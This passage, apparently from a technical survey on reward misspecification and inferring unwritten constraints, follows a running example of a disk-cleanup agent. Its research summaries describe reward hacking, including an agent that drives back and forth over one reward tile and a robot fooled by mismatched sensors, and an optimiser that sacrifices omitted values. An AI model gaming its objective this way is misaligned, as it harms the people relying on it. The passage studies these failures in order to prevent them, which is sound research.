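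The method also needs a reference point, because a reward has meaning only in comparison with something. If keeping group C counts as 0, deleting it scores 150 or −450, and the cautious choice is to keep it. But a programmer could equally set deletion to 0. Keeping the group would then score −150 or +450, so the same cautious agent would delete it to avoid the possible −150. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out this problem and compare three reference points. The average behaviour from training worked best in their trials, though they think the right choice will vary with the situation.

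### Terrain that the designer forgot

The method was tested in Lavaland, a gridworld in which a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The measure was how often the robot entered lava, compared with a robot that took the written reward literally.

In two simple versions of the experiment, the robot's features identified each kind of terrain directly. The first version tested side effects. The training maps contained no lava, so the weight on lava was arbitrary. The second tested reward hacking. The robot had two sensors whose readings always matched in training, but in the test maps one sensor registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. In both versions, the robot that used inverse reward design went wrong less often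 than the robot that took its reward function literally. When the sensor readings differed, it headed for a target on which they matched.

The server has a similar pair of sensors. Free space on this disk and free space across the whole company rise together when the agent deletes files, but only the first rises when it moves the logs onto a colleague's disk. An agent that treats both as possible meanings of "gigabytes freed" and plans for whichever is lower gains nothing by moving files.

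The harder versions had no lava feature. Each square produced 50 numbers, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. In one version, the designer took 1,000 samples of target, dirt and grass and fitted a linear reward to values of +1, +0.1 and −0.2 respectively. Many reward functions fit those three terrains equally well but assign different rewards to lava, so worst-case planning steered the robot away from it. The results roughly matched those of the simple versions.

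In the other version, a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, and the designer wrote the reward on the labels. Every method did worse here. The classifier had no label for lava and was fairly likely to call at least one lava square a target. An agent that sorts files into "build files" and "logs" before planning would have the same trouble with experiment results, because the sorting hides that they are a new kind of file.

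These tests involved no human designers. The researchers picked the written rewards at random in the simple versions and fixed them in advance in the others, and their model assumes that the designer's mistakes are unsystematic. They say that the robot avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, along with bad ones. On the server, there is a 70% chance that the cautious agent is preserving 150 GB that nobody wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the posterior would be better used to ask the designer follow-up questions.

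### Getting more evidence from the designer

A designer who supplies one finished reward shows only what they think is best in the training environment. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) replaces that reward with a series of questions that the designer answers before the system goes into use. For each question, the designer picks which of a small set of rewards would work best. The program chooses the question whose answer should be most informative about the true reward.

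In their example, an assistant buys flights for Alice, who would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks the best flight on offer, a $7 non-stop, and never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. The program then offers her two rewards that both ignore layovers. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants, but her choice of the $8 flight shows that she would pay more than $2 to avoid flying overnight.

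Asking the designer about second-best options can yield much more information than learning only which option is best. With four candidate rewards and a designer who never errs, ordinary inverse reward design has four possible outcomes, one for each reward that could be best. Pairwise questions can recover the complete ranking, which has 24 possible orders.

Mindermann and colleagues measured regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with the best possible behaviour, on a flight-shopping task and a navigation task. Each task had 20 features, and they tested the agent in 100 new environments. Asking the designer small questions gave lower regret than full inverse reward design after as few as five answers. Because long lists of weights are hard to compare, they also tried a version in which the designer sets the weight of one or a few features and the program fixes the rest. This version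 worked even with one feature per question.

The designers here were also simulated, and the program assumed their exact error rate, which made the test favourable to it. No question about a training environment can reveal the weight of a feature that never appears there. For example, if the test servers hold no experiment results, every reward in every question leads to the same behaviour towards such results.

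Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, studied how people design rewards. Designers usually tune one reward until it works in every training environment, but a change that fixes it in one environment often breaks it in another. Ratner and colleagues instead let people write a separate reward for each environment and treated each as evidence about one true reward. Their program multiplies the likelihoods to get the combined posterior over the true reward.

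In the server example, the designer could write a separate reward for each machine, without having to find one rule that suits both. The reward might be "one point per gigabyte" for a machine with build files and logs, and "one point per gigabyte, but nothing for experiment results" for a machine with experiment results. With the two rules and the β used above, the second reward would raise the chance that somebody needs group C from 30% to about 70%.

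In a gridworld study with 30 online participants and a robot-arm study with 60, designing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average than designing a joint one and produced 69.8% less regret in new environments. Participants rated the process 84.6% higher for ease of use. To check whether the gain came only from treating rewards as evidence, Ratner and colleagues applied the same inference to the joint reward. This improved the joint reward's results, but the separate rewards still did better.

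The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five features. With two or all five, the methods performed about the same. The saving in time was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. A larger limitation is that Ratner and colleagues showed participants the path the robot should take, so participants had to translate a known intention into numbers but did not have to work out what they wanted.

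### Comparisons, demonstrations and the choice of environment

People can also give evidence without writing any reward. They can demonstrate the task, correct the agent's attempt, stop it, or say which of two attempts they prefer. The usual model of a preference is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(first preferred) = exp(β*r*₁) / (exp(β*r*₁) + exp(β*r*₂))

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the true rewards of the two attempts. Suppose someone who knows whether anybody needs group C compares deleting A and B with deleting A and C. The first plan is worth 200. The second is worth 270 if nobody needs group C and −330 if somebody does. At β = 0.01, the person prefers the first plan with probability 33% in one case and 99.5% in the other. That single answer raises the chance that somebody needs group C from 30% to 56%.

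Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared these kinds of feedback in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. They assumed a teacher who never errs, so each answer rules out every reward that contradicts it. With budgets of up to 20 answers, demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards most, because one demonstration implies that the chosen action beats all the alternatives at each step. With unlimited answers, comparisons narrow them most, because they can rank two bad attempts, whereas a demonstration shows only that the best attempt beats the rest.

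They also proved that unlimited feedback may not be enough if it all comes from one environment. If attempts in the first environment never differ in some combination of features that matters in the second, changing the reward's weight on that combination doesn't change any comparison in the first. On the test servers, for example, every comparison would come out the same whether the weight on experiment results was +1, −3 or −1,000.

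Their algorithm therefore chooses environments before feedback. It repeatedly adds the environment that rules out the most remaining rewards, then picks feedback within the chosen environments in the same way. It was tested on two kinds of gridworld, with 50 layouts of each and 10 held back for testing. On the held-out layouts, the learned rewards had no regret in the simpler gridworld and close to zero in the other, which contained lava. Choosing feedback at random left more regret with the same number of answers. The algorithm also used fewer layouts, for example an average of 4.3 instead of 5.2 for demonstrations in the simpler gridworld. Emergency stops did worst, with an average regret of 0.188 across all 50 lava layouts, compared with zero for the other three kinds of feedback.

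The teacher in these experiments was a program that knew the true reward and used it to choose informative feedback. A designer who is unsure of the true reward cannot do this, so the results are best read as showing how much good teaching could achieve. The lava world also had hand-made features for lava, so its designers had already thought of the hazard.

| Method | What the human does | Reported gain | Who took part |
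|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Writes one reward and records where it was meant to work | Fewer entries into lava than taking the reward literally | Nobody; simulated rewards |
| Mindermann and colleagues | Answers a series of small questions about rewards | Lower regret than the method above after as few as five answers | Simulated designers |
| Ratner and colleagues | Writes a separate reward for each environment | 51.4% less time and 69.8% less regret than one joint reward | 30 and 60 online participants |
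| Larian and colleagues | Gives feedback in environments that an algorithm picks | Zero or near-zero regret on most held-out tests | A simulated teacher who knows the true reward |

### Why behaviour does not determine a reward

Different rewards can fit the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless; for example, doubling every reward changes no preference. Some disappears when the agent sees behaviour in enough different environments. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a third kind, which more observation cannot remove.

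A person can be modelled as a reward and a planner, where the planner turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. Suppose an administrator never deletes colleagues' experiment results. She may value the results and act sensibly, she may want them destroyed and always do the opposite of what she wants, or she may have no preferences and act from habit. All three explanations predict the same action on every server anyone could show her.

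An agent acting on her behalf would protect the results under the first explanation and destroy them under the second. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, if every reward remains possible, then whatever the agent does, its loss under some reward is at least half the loss from the worst possible mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual scientific preference for the simplest explanation doesn't help to infer what the administrator wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation. Any explanation of the administrator has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour. An explanation such as "she has no preferences and simply does this" needs almost nothing more, so it is close to the simplest possible. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds very little, so simplicity can hardly distinguish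 what she wants from its exact opposite. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because in a contrived one any explanation can be short.

A critic can reply that the argument shows that the realistic explanation is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the behaviour. People have goals and make plans, and the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour might work by representing those goals. In that case the empty explanation would be no simpler than the realistic one. A critic can also reply that the same reasoning would apply to physics. Physicists could explain every event by a "law" that simply lists what happens, but nobody concludes from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

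The first reply identifies a real gap, because the argument treats realistic explanations less formally than empty ones. The comparison with physics is less convincing. All the explanations of the administrator's behaviour predict it equally well, so testing their predictions can't show which ones are wrong. The choice between them matters only when an agent tries to give her what she wants. Even if simplicity ruled out the empty explanations, the reversed one would still be nearly as simple as the realistic one.

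Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding assumptions about rewards or planners that can't be learned from observation. They note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that people already share such assumptions. Inverse reward design makes one by taking β to be positive, which means that the designer's choices tend to favour what the designer wants. This rules out a designer who systematically chooses the opposite.

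Such an assumption can still be wrong in ordinary ways. Suppose the owner of some old logs would be glad to have the 80 GB back but puts off deleting them every month for ten months. At β = 0.01, someone who doesn't need the logs would keep them in any one month with probability 31%, and in all ten with probability about 1 in 120,000. Someone who needs them would keep them all ten times with probability 95%. An agent that starts with a 5% chance that the owner needs the logs therefore ends up more than 99.9% sure that they do. The model allows for random mistakes but not for procrastination, which repeats the same mistake every month.

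### When the true reward is not in the set

Every method here spreads probability over a set of candidate rewards that somebody chose. Those probabilities must add up to 1 even if all the candidates are wrong, so evidence can make the agent confident in whichever wrong candidate fits it best. Planning for the worst case does not protect against this, because the worst case comes from the same set.

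Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a Lavaland robot that perceives terrain only as red, green and blue values. A weighted sum of these values probably cannot give each terrain its proper reward, so the true reward is outside the set the method considers, and they would not expect the method to work.

Two copies of the same file cause a similar failure on the server. Losing either copy does no harm, but losing both does 600 units of harm. No weighted sum of "first copy deleted" and "second copy deleted" can express this, because both weights must be zero for the single deletions to be harmless, and the sum then treats losing both as harmless too. Tests that delete one copy at a time would make the agent steadily more confident that both weights are zero.

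Mindermann and colleagues produced this failure in their experiments. They gave the simulated designer a true reward that included interactions between features, but ran the inference as if the reward were a simple weighted sum. The agent's posterior had little uncertainty left, yet its regret in new environments was still high. When they let the inference consider rewards with interactions, regret fell. The questions to the designer stayed as simple as before, so the wider set of candidates added no work for the human in this case, although somebody still had to list the features.

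## Learning constraints that nobody has written down

Inverse reward design treats the weights in a reward as uncertain, but often the reward is fine and the designer has only left out a prohibition. "Free as much space as possible" describes the server agent's job well enough, as long as the agent leaves other people's results alone. An administrator who has cleared the server for years may follow that rule without having written it down, and her choices are evidence of the rule.

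### Inferring a prohibition from what someone avoids

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning takes demonstrations and a known reward, and looks for constraints that would explain why the demonstrator passed up reward. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) approached this by sampling plans that would have scored higher than the demonstrated one. Anything that those plans do and the demonstrator does not is a candidate for a constraint. The candidates then need ranking, and Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ranked them by probability. Their model assumes that the demonstrator usually, but not always, picks a plan with a high reward:

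P(ξ | *C*) = exp(β*R*(ξ)) / *Z*(*C*) if plan ξ breaks no constraint in *C*, and 0 otherwise

Here *R*(ξ) is the known reward of the plan, β again measures the demonstrator's skill, and *Z*(*C*) is the sum of exp(β*R*) over all the plans that *C* permits. Adding a constraint removes plans from that sum, which makes every remaining plan more probable. The most likely constraint is the one that removes the most probability without ruling out anything the demonstrator did.

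Suppose the same four groups fill up every month, and every month the administrator deletes A and B and leaves C and D. Deleting the experiment results in C as well would have freed 150 GB more. With β = 0.01 per gigabyte, someone who cared only about space would delete C in 82% of clean-ups and D in 62%. A constraint against deleting C therefore rules out 82% of the probability and is consistent with everything she did. The method can't forbid deleting A or B, because she deleted both every month. It first infers "never delete C", and then "never delete D".

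Each clean-up she carried out is 5.5 times as probable if C is forbidden as it is if C is allowed. Scobee and Sastry give all candidate constraints the same prior probability. If the agent instead starts from the table's 30% chance that somebody needs group C, one clean-up raises that chance to 70% and three raise it to 98.6%.

Their algorithm adds one constraint at a time, each time choosing the one that removes the most remaining probability. They prove that the resulting set removes at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size. The algorithm stops when another constraint would barely improve the match between predicted and observed behaviour. Without such a check, the best-scoring set of constraints would forbid everything the demonstrator did not do.

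The check is weaker than it looks because it measures only the proportions in which the demonstrator chose each plan, not how many demonstrations she gave. On the server, forbidding C improves the match by 1.7. Even forbidding the deletion of an empty folder improves it by 0.7, because the model expects people to delete worthless files half the time. Scobee and Sastry chose a threshold of 0.1, so after a single clean-up the method would forbid deleting anything the administrator left alone. Further clean-ups help only if she deletes something new, which removes a false constraint. In Scobee and Sastry's simulations, the share of false constraints fell as the number of demonstrations rose.

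They also tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm learned the volunteers' usual preference for short routes from walks without the obstacle, then inferred which one-foot squares they were avoiding. It found the obstacle, but it missed some of the obstacle's squares and wrongly marked three clear squares.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to problems with too many states and actions to list. It uses a neural network to give each action in each state a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). Training alternates between two steps. First, a policy learns to collect as much reward as it can under the current scores. Then the network is updated to raise the scores of what the expert did and lower the scores of what the policy did. Another term in the loss pushes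 all scores towards 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible while still accounting for the expert's behaviour.

One test of the method involved reward hacking. An agent on a rectangular track earns 3 points each time it drives onto a tile marked with a dollar sign. The designers want it to circle the track, but an unconstrained agent earns more by driving back and forth over one tile. Given demonstrations from an expert that circled the track, the method produced an agent that performed as well as the expert, without anyone having to describe the cheat.

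Both methods assume that the outcome of each action is certain. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, dropped that assumption and inferred the demonstrator's tolerance for risk along with the constraints.

### Habits, and limits that never came up

Perhaps nobody needs the experiment results, and the administrator leaves them alone because her clean-up script is older than group C and lists only build files and logs. The agent would then learn her habit as a constraint.

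The opposite error is to miss a real constraint because it never affected her choices. Like a designer's tests, her clean-ups give no evidence about group C if the server holds no experiment results. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm made this error in a simulated grid, where agents travelled from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. One true constraint banned diagonal moves up and to the left. Hardly any agent would have made such a move anyway, so its absence from the demonstrations was little evidence of a ban, and the algorithm did not infer one.

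When a method mistakes an expert's habit for a constraint, the agent loses reward, usually on a new task. Anwar and colleagues transferred constraints learned from a simulated four-legged robot to a simple point-shaped robot and to a copy of the original with two legs disabled. Agents trained under constraints from either of two simpler learning methods broke no rules but earned less than an agent that ignored the constraints, which suggests that those constraints forbade too much. Only the agents that used Anwar and colleagues' constraints matched the expert. One of the simpler methods had done as well as theirs on the original robot, so a test on the original task would not have exposed the problem.

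A missed constraint goes unnoticed until the agent reaches a situation where breaking it improves the objective, and the agent then causes harm. For group C, missing a real constraint is three times as bad as obeying a false one, so the agent should leave C alone unless it is at least 75% sure that nobody needs the group.

Watching the same person do different jobs helps with both errors. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) give the example of a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whether it is making toast or washing up. They collect demonstrations of several tasks with different rewards and look for one constraint that explains all of them. Suppose the administrator also has to cut the number of files so the nightly backup finishes on time. If she deletes old experiment results for that job, the supposed ban on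 deleting them was just a habit from the first job.

Kim and colleagues treat the inference as a game in which one player learns policies that earn reward within the current constraint, and the other picks the constraint that best separates those policies from the expert's. In the single-task version, the constraint's limit equals the expert's own average cost, so an expert's occasional slips do not rule the constraint out. Scobee and Sastry's method does not allow for such slips, so one month in which the administrator deleted experiment results by mistake would permanently rule out a constraint against deleting them.

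For a single task, Kim and colleagues prove that the learned policy earns at least as much reward as the expert and is almost as safe under the true constraint, if the true constraint is among the candidates. Their proof does not guarantee recovering the true constraint, because two constraints that differ only in states the expert never visits fit the demonstrations equally well. Identifying it exactly takes as many distinct experts as there are pairs of states and actions, and each expert must be giving up reward because of the constraint. The model of the old logs has five states and three actions, so it would take 15 experts.

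### Learning the limit from comparisons

Comparisons only require someone who can look at two attempts and say which was worse, whereas demonstrations require someone who can do the job well. The best-known method of this kind was developed for language models, which companies commonly train by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

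When annotators give a single overall comparison of two replies, each of them has to weigh usefulness against harm privately. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separates the two questions. Annotators marked each reply as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, then ranked the two replies once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For a question about how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. The rankings train two networks, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm.

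A ranking alone is not enough to determine where the limit lies. Dai and colleagues solved this by imagining a reply on the boundary between safe and unsafe and giving it a cost of 0. They treated each "unsafe" label as a comparison in which the reply was more harmful than the imaginary one. Training pushes the costs of unsafe replies above 0 and the costs of safe replies below 0.

Dai and colleagues wanted every reply to have a cost of 0 or less. This was hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they constrained the average cost instead, as in a constrained Markov decision process, with a limit that the designers can adjust. They applied three rounds of this to Alpaca-7B, a small language model, and from the second round onwards added new prompts by trying to provoke harmful replies. Human evaluators judged the final model significantly more helpful and less harmful than the original.

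Most later work kept the two models and changed how the constraint works. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extended the method to models that also take images. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty, whereas Dai and colleagues adjusted the penalty during training. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), one successor replaced the limit on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high confidence, and another constrained the whole distribution of costs. That paper's own method balances reward against cost while the model writes its reply, without changing the model's weights.

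Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, found a problem with the cost model. Comparisons and safety labels fix the order of the costs and whether each is above or below 0, but a limit on the average also depends on their sizes. Suppose the administrators will accept an average loss of half a needed file per clean-up. If nine clean-ups lose nothing and the tenth loses ten files, the average is one file, twice the limit. A cost model that scored the nine good clean-ups at −1 and the bad one at +3 would rank and label all ten correctly, but the average score would be −0.6, which is within the model's limit of 0. The bad clean-up would need a score above 9 to push the average over that limit.

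Li and colleagues argue that harm is often distributed in this way because one accident leads to others. A robot that hits one obstacle is more likely to hit the next. Their method assumes that both the cost function and its threshold are unknown. It absorbs the threshold into the cost, so that the agent maximises expected reward subject to E[*Ĉ*] ≤ 0, where *Ĉ* is the learned cost of a whole run. The data are pairs of runs, with a label for which was better and a label for whether each was safe. The loss has three parts:

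- a comparison term, which uses the Bradley–Terry model to make the worse run in each pair cost more;
- a safety term, which pushes safe runs below 0 and unsafe runs above a margin δ;
- a spread term, which rewards variation among the costs, because a policy learns little from costs that are nearly all the same.

Li and colleagues' main change is the margin, which they call a dead zone. For an unsafe run that currently scores 0, the safety term pushes the cost upwards with a strength of 0.5 when there is no margin and 0.73 when δ = 1. They prove that, under the safety term, the margin always raises the costs of unsafe runs. This corrects the error in the right direction, but the proof does not give the size of the correction. The method therefore trains the cost model on existing data first, then labels small batches of new runs while the policy is learning. If the model predicts more or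 fewer unsafe runs than the labels show, the method adjusts the margin to close the gap.

They also prove that, under standard assumptions about learning rates and smoothness, training converges to a policy that is locally optimal for the learned constraint. The evidence that the learned constraint matches the true one comes from experiments, because the theorem does not establish this. The table gives the reward and the true cost for three simulated navigation tasks, averaged over five training runs.

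| Task (cost limit) | Agent given the true cost | Li and colleagues | Standard comparison model | Earlier method with labels on segments of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 23.5 reward, 20.7 cost | 23.4 reward, 18.5 cost | 24.3 reward, 27.0 cost | 5.8 reward, 8.2 cost |
| Push (35) | 4.8 reward, 36.2 cost | 3.2 reward, 34.9 cost | 4.1 reward, 41.9 cost | 1.1 reward, 20.1 cost |
| Button (40) | 9.0 reward, 38.3 cost | 8.7 reward, 37.5 cost | 9.0 reward, 50.8 cost | −2.0 reward, 4.3 cost |

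The standard model broke the limit on all three tasks, as expected from the argument about averages. The earlier method stayed far below the limits and earned little reward, which looks like the habit error. Li and colleagues' method also kept within the limit on three tasks that involved moving fast and two driving tasks. Staying within the limits reduced its reward. On the Push task, it earned about a third less than the agent that knew the true cost.

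The results depended heavily on the margin δ. Of the four values tested, 1 worked best, while 0.1 was too small to fix the problem and 2 made the agent too cautious. Li and colleagues could compare these values because they had the true cost from the simulator, which a designer with an unwritten constraint does not have. The labels collected during training were also necessary, since a version without them broke the limits on both the Goal and Push tasks. The method also assumes that the labels are correct and consistent, but administrators who disagree about what people need would not supply such labels.

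Li and colleagues also ran a small test on a language model with Dai and colleagues' data. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the new method's replies for harmlessness 82.1% of the time, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF. Helpfulness scores were almost equal.

### Approaching an unknown limit from the safe side

An agent can learn a constraint from labelled bad runs only if some bad runs happen. When even one is unacceptable, the agent can instead start from a setting it knows is safe and move outwards in small steps. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues published in 2015, does this for settings that the agent can vary continuously, such as the gains of a drone's controller.

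*Efficient sample selection for safe learning* (2022) describes an algorithm that fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an error range for every setting, including untried ones. The algorithm uses the pessimistic end of the range to work out which settings are safe. Among these, it considers trying next those that might be the best and those whose measurement might let it enlarge the safe set. After each trial, it updates the model and the safe set.

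Suppose the server agent can delete files at different speeds, and deleting too fast slows the server for everyone. Users will accept a response time of up to 200 milliseconds, but nobody knows which speed pushes it past that. At 10 GB a minute the response time is 100 milliseconds. If the agent can assume that each extra gigabyte a minute adds at most 4 milliseconds, it has room for another 25, so 35 GB a minute must be safe. It tries that speed and measures 120 milliseconds, so 55 is also safe. If it measures 160 there, it can go to 65, and by continuing this way it approaches the limit without crossing it.

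The agent's safety depends on the assumption that a small change in speed has a small effect. Formally, the method assumes that the safety measure is Lipschitz continuous, which means that it cannot change by more than a known constant (here 4) times the change in the setting. The Gaussian process also assumes that nearby settings have similar outcomes. If the disk's cache instead fills up at 40 GB a minute and the response time jumps to two seconds, the agent cannot predict the jump from its measurement at 35, and its next step, to 55, breaks the limit. Without a bound on how quickly things can change, the agent cannot infer anything about one speed from a measurement at another, so it can never leave its starting point safely. A bound that is too generous is safe but slows the agent down. At 20 milliseconds per gigabyte, for example, the first step would be 5 GB a minute instead of 25.

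SafeOpt also can't cross an unsafe gap to reach a better region. *GoSafe* (2021) extends it to look for the best safe setting overall. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018), which builds on the same approach, notes that SafeOpt suits problems in which one decision does not change the conditions for the next.

Deleting files does change those conditions, and it lacks smoothness. The agent has no scale that places experiment results just beyond old logs, and if nobody complained when it deleted the first 90% of a thesis, that would not show that the last 10% is safe to delete. SafeOpt could set the speed of the clean-up, but it could not identify which files people need.

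### Requests with an unstated condition

Large language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people expect, so they may be able to supply missing constraints without demonstrations or labels. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated tasks, mostly modelled on actions available on an iPhone. The tasks fall into four categories, and each request sounds simple but has a condition that the user would expect the agent to notice.

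| Category | Scenarios | Example request | Unstated requirement | Best pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reasoning | 70 | Turn on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment | Emergency contacts can still get through | 51.4% (GPT-5.2-pro) |
| Catastrophic risk | 56 | Delete old documents to free up space | Keep active projects and files with no backup | 50.0% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Privacy and security | 46 | Forward an email thread to a new vendor | Remove internal comments about pricing | 47.8% (GPT-5.2-pro) |
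| Accessibility | 33 | Set up video calling for a user with impaired vision | Turn on high contrast, larger text and voice guidance | 48.5% (GPT-5) |

One language model simulated the phone and another checked each run against a list of criteria, such as whether the agent had looked at the backup status before deleting a file. An agent passed a scenario only if it met every criterion. GPT-5.2-pro had the highest pass rate, 48.3%, but its lead over GPT-5 (44.9%) was within the statistical uncertainty. On average GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7% of the criteria in a scenario, so many of its failures were partial.

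Sirdeshmukh and Wetter chose hard scenarios, so these rates do not measure how often agents miss unstated conditions in ordinary use. They had a program revise each draft until a strong model failed it, then kept the scenario only if at least one leading model scored 70% or less and at least one scored 100%. This selection lowers the scores. It can also distort comparisons between models, since a scenario may be included only because one particular model failed it. The models date from around the start of 2026 or earlier, and developers have released stronger ones since.

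The failures are still informative, because reviewers had checked that an agent could discover every condition by looking. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 runs in which an agent met some criteria and missed others. In one common pattern, the agent acted on what it saw first without checking the calendar, the connected devices or the existing settings. In others, it turned on the main feature but not the settings that feature depended on, or changed something without considering whether the change should be temporary. Giving models more time to reason raised the pass rate by at most about 1.5 percentage points. Agents could not ask the user anything, so the test could not measure whether they would have recognised the need to ask.

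## When the description of the problem leaves something out

The simulated phone in Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's test recorded every unstated condition, so the agents could have found them all by looking. A condition is much harder to find when the problem description has no place for it.

The server table has no column for whether a group of files is the only copy. Suppose the old logs in group B are the only copy, and the penalty for destroying them when somebody needs them is 6,000 GB instead of 600. Deleting them is then worth 80 − 0.05 × 6,000 = −220, compared with 80 − 0.05 × 600 = 50 under the original table. The value of deleting A and B together falls from 164 to −106, and the best plan becomes deleting A alone, which is worth 114.

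No calculation on the original table can show this. A worst-case constraint would widen the ranges of the numbers already in the table but would not add the missing one. The designer could raise the penalty to 6,000 for every group, but the agent would then also keep logs that have a good backup.

### Attributes that the objective does not mention

An omission can do more than make one estimate wrong. Spare copies take up disk space, so an agent that earns a point for every gigabyte freed gains by deleting them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an omission of this kind makes optimisation harmful. Their model has five parts:

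- The state of the world is a list of *L* attributes, and the designer always prefers more of each.
- The attributes share a budget. Once the budget is used up, the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The objective is a proxy that mentions only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is less than *L*, and rewards more of each.
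- The agent changes the world gradually and eventually pushes its score as close to the maximum as it can get.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the budget limits the sum of their squares to 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

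Suppose the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. As it moves resources towards the first two, the proxy score rises throughout. The total rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and then falls. At the end, revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each, the other two are 0, and the total is 14.1, lower than at the start.

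The theorem says when this has to happen. The condition is that, for any level of utility *u*, the possible states with utility of at least *u* form a closed and bounded region. In other words, if the agent changes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than *u*. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Pick any level *u*. Because the region is closed and bounded, one of its states has the highest proxy score.
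2. From that state, the agent can lower an omitted attribute slightly and spend what this releases on an attribute in the proxy. This is possible if the omitted attribute's floor is low enough.
3. The proxy score is now higher than that of any state with utility of at least *u*.
4. An agent that keeps pushing its score towards the maximum will therefore end up below *u*.

The argument works for any *u*, so only the floors limit the harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if the condition fails, an agent can fully optimise some incomplete proxy without a permanent fall in utility.

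### Testing the assumptions

The condition can fail, for example, when two attributes add up to at most 10 and the designer values the first at 2 a unit and the second at 1. An objective that includes only the first attribute causes no harm, because each unit the agent moves from the second to the first gains 1, however many it has already moved. Harm occurs only if moving more units eventually loses value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, given some further technical conditions, it is enough for each extra unit of every attribute to add less value or use more resources than the one before. Backups seem to fit this description, since the tenth spare copy is worth very little and the last remaining copy is worth a lot.

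The floors limit the possible loss, so they matter more than "arbitrarily low utility" suggests. In the recommendation example, if no attribute can go below 0, the designer ends up only 1.9 points worse off than at the start. On the server, the agent cannot do more damage than deleting everything.

The theorem also requires the omitted attribute to compete with something in the objective. Spare copies compete with free space, but folder names hardly do, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the agent to ruin them. It might still rename them by accident. The theorem describes where optimisation ends, not how quickly it gets there. An agent with a target of 200 GB stops long before the limit, but when the logs are the only copy, it has already done harm by then.

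The assumption that is easiest to miss is that the designer knows the true utility function. In the model, the designer knows that community well-being matters but cannot put it into the objective. The designer of the server agent, by contrast, may not have thought of backups at all. This difference barely affects the theorem, which applies to any omitted attribute, but it matters for the remedies.

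If the proxy assigns the same value to the attributes it includes as the designer does, and the agent holds every omitted attribute fixed, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is difficult to hold a large and unknown set of attributes fixed.

The designer can also revise the objective regularly. This fails against the worst possible agent, which might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the safest response is to switch it off immediately. Revision works if the agent is efficient, meaning that it lowers omitted attributes only as far as gains in the proxy require. At each revision, the designer lists in the proxy the *J* attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of budget. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small enough gains in this proxy always raise true utility. In the example, the designer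 should start with revenue and engagement, which yield the most at first. Once all four attributes reach 5, they yield the same, and stopping the agent there gives a total of 20, the best possible.

The agent must also change the world slowly compared with how often the designer checks it. If the agent both holds the omitted attributes fixed and accepts regular revisions, the designer can in general reach the best state by repeatedly choosing the attributes that yield the most and the least.

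### Learning that a variable exists

Someone who has never thought of backups cannot rank them, but the agent may be able to find out that they matter. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) describes an agent that starts out knowing only some of the relevant variables and actions. It can ask an expert who knows the whole problem and is always right.

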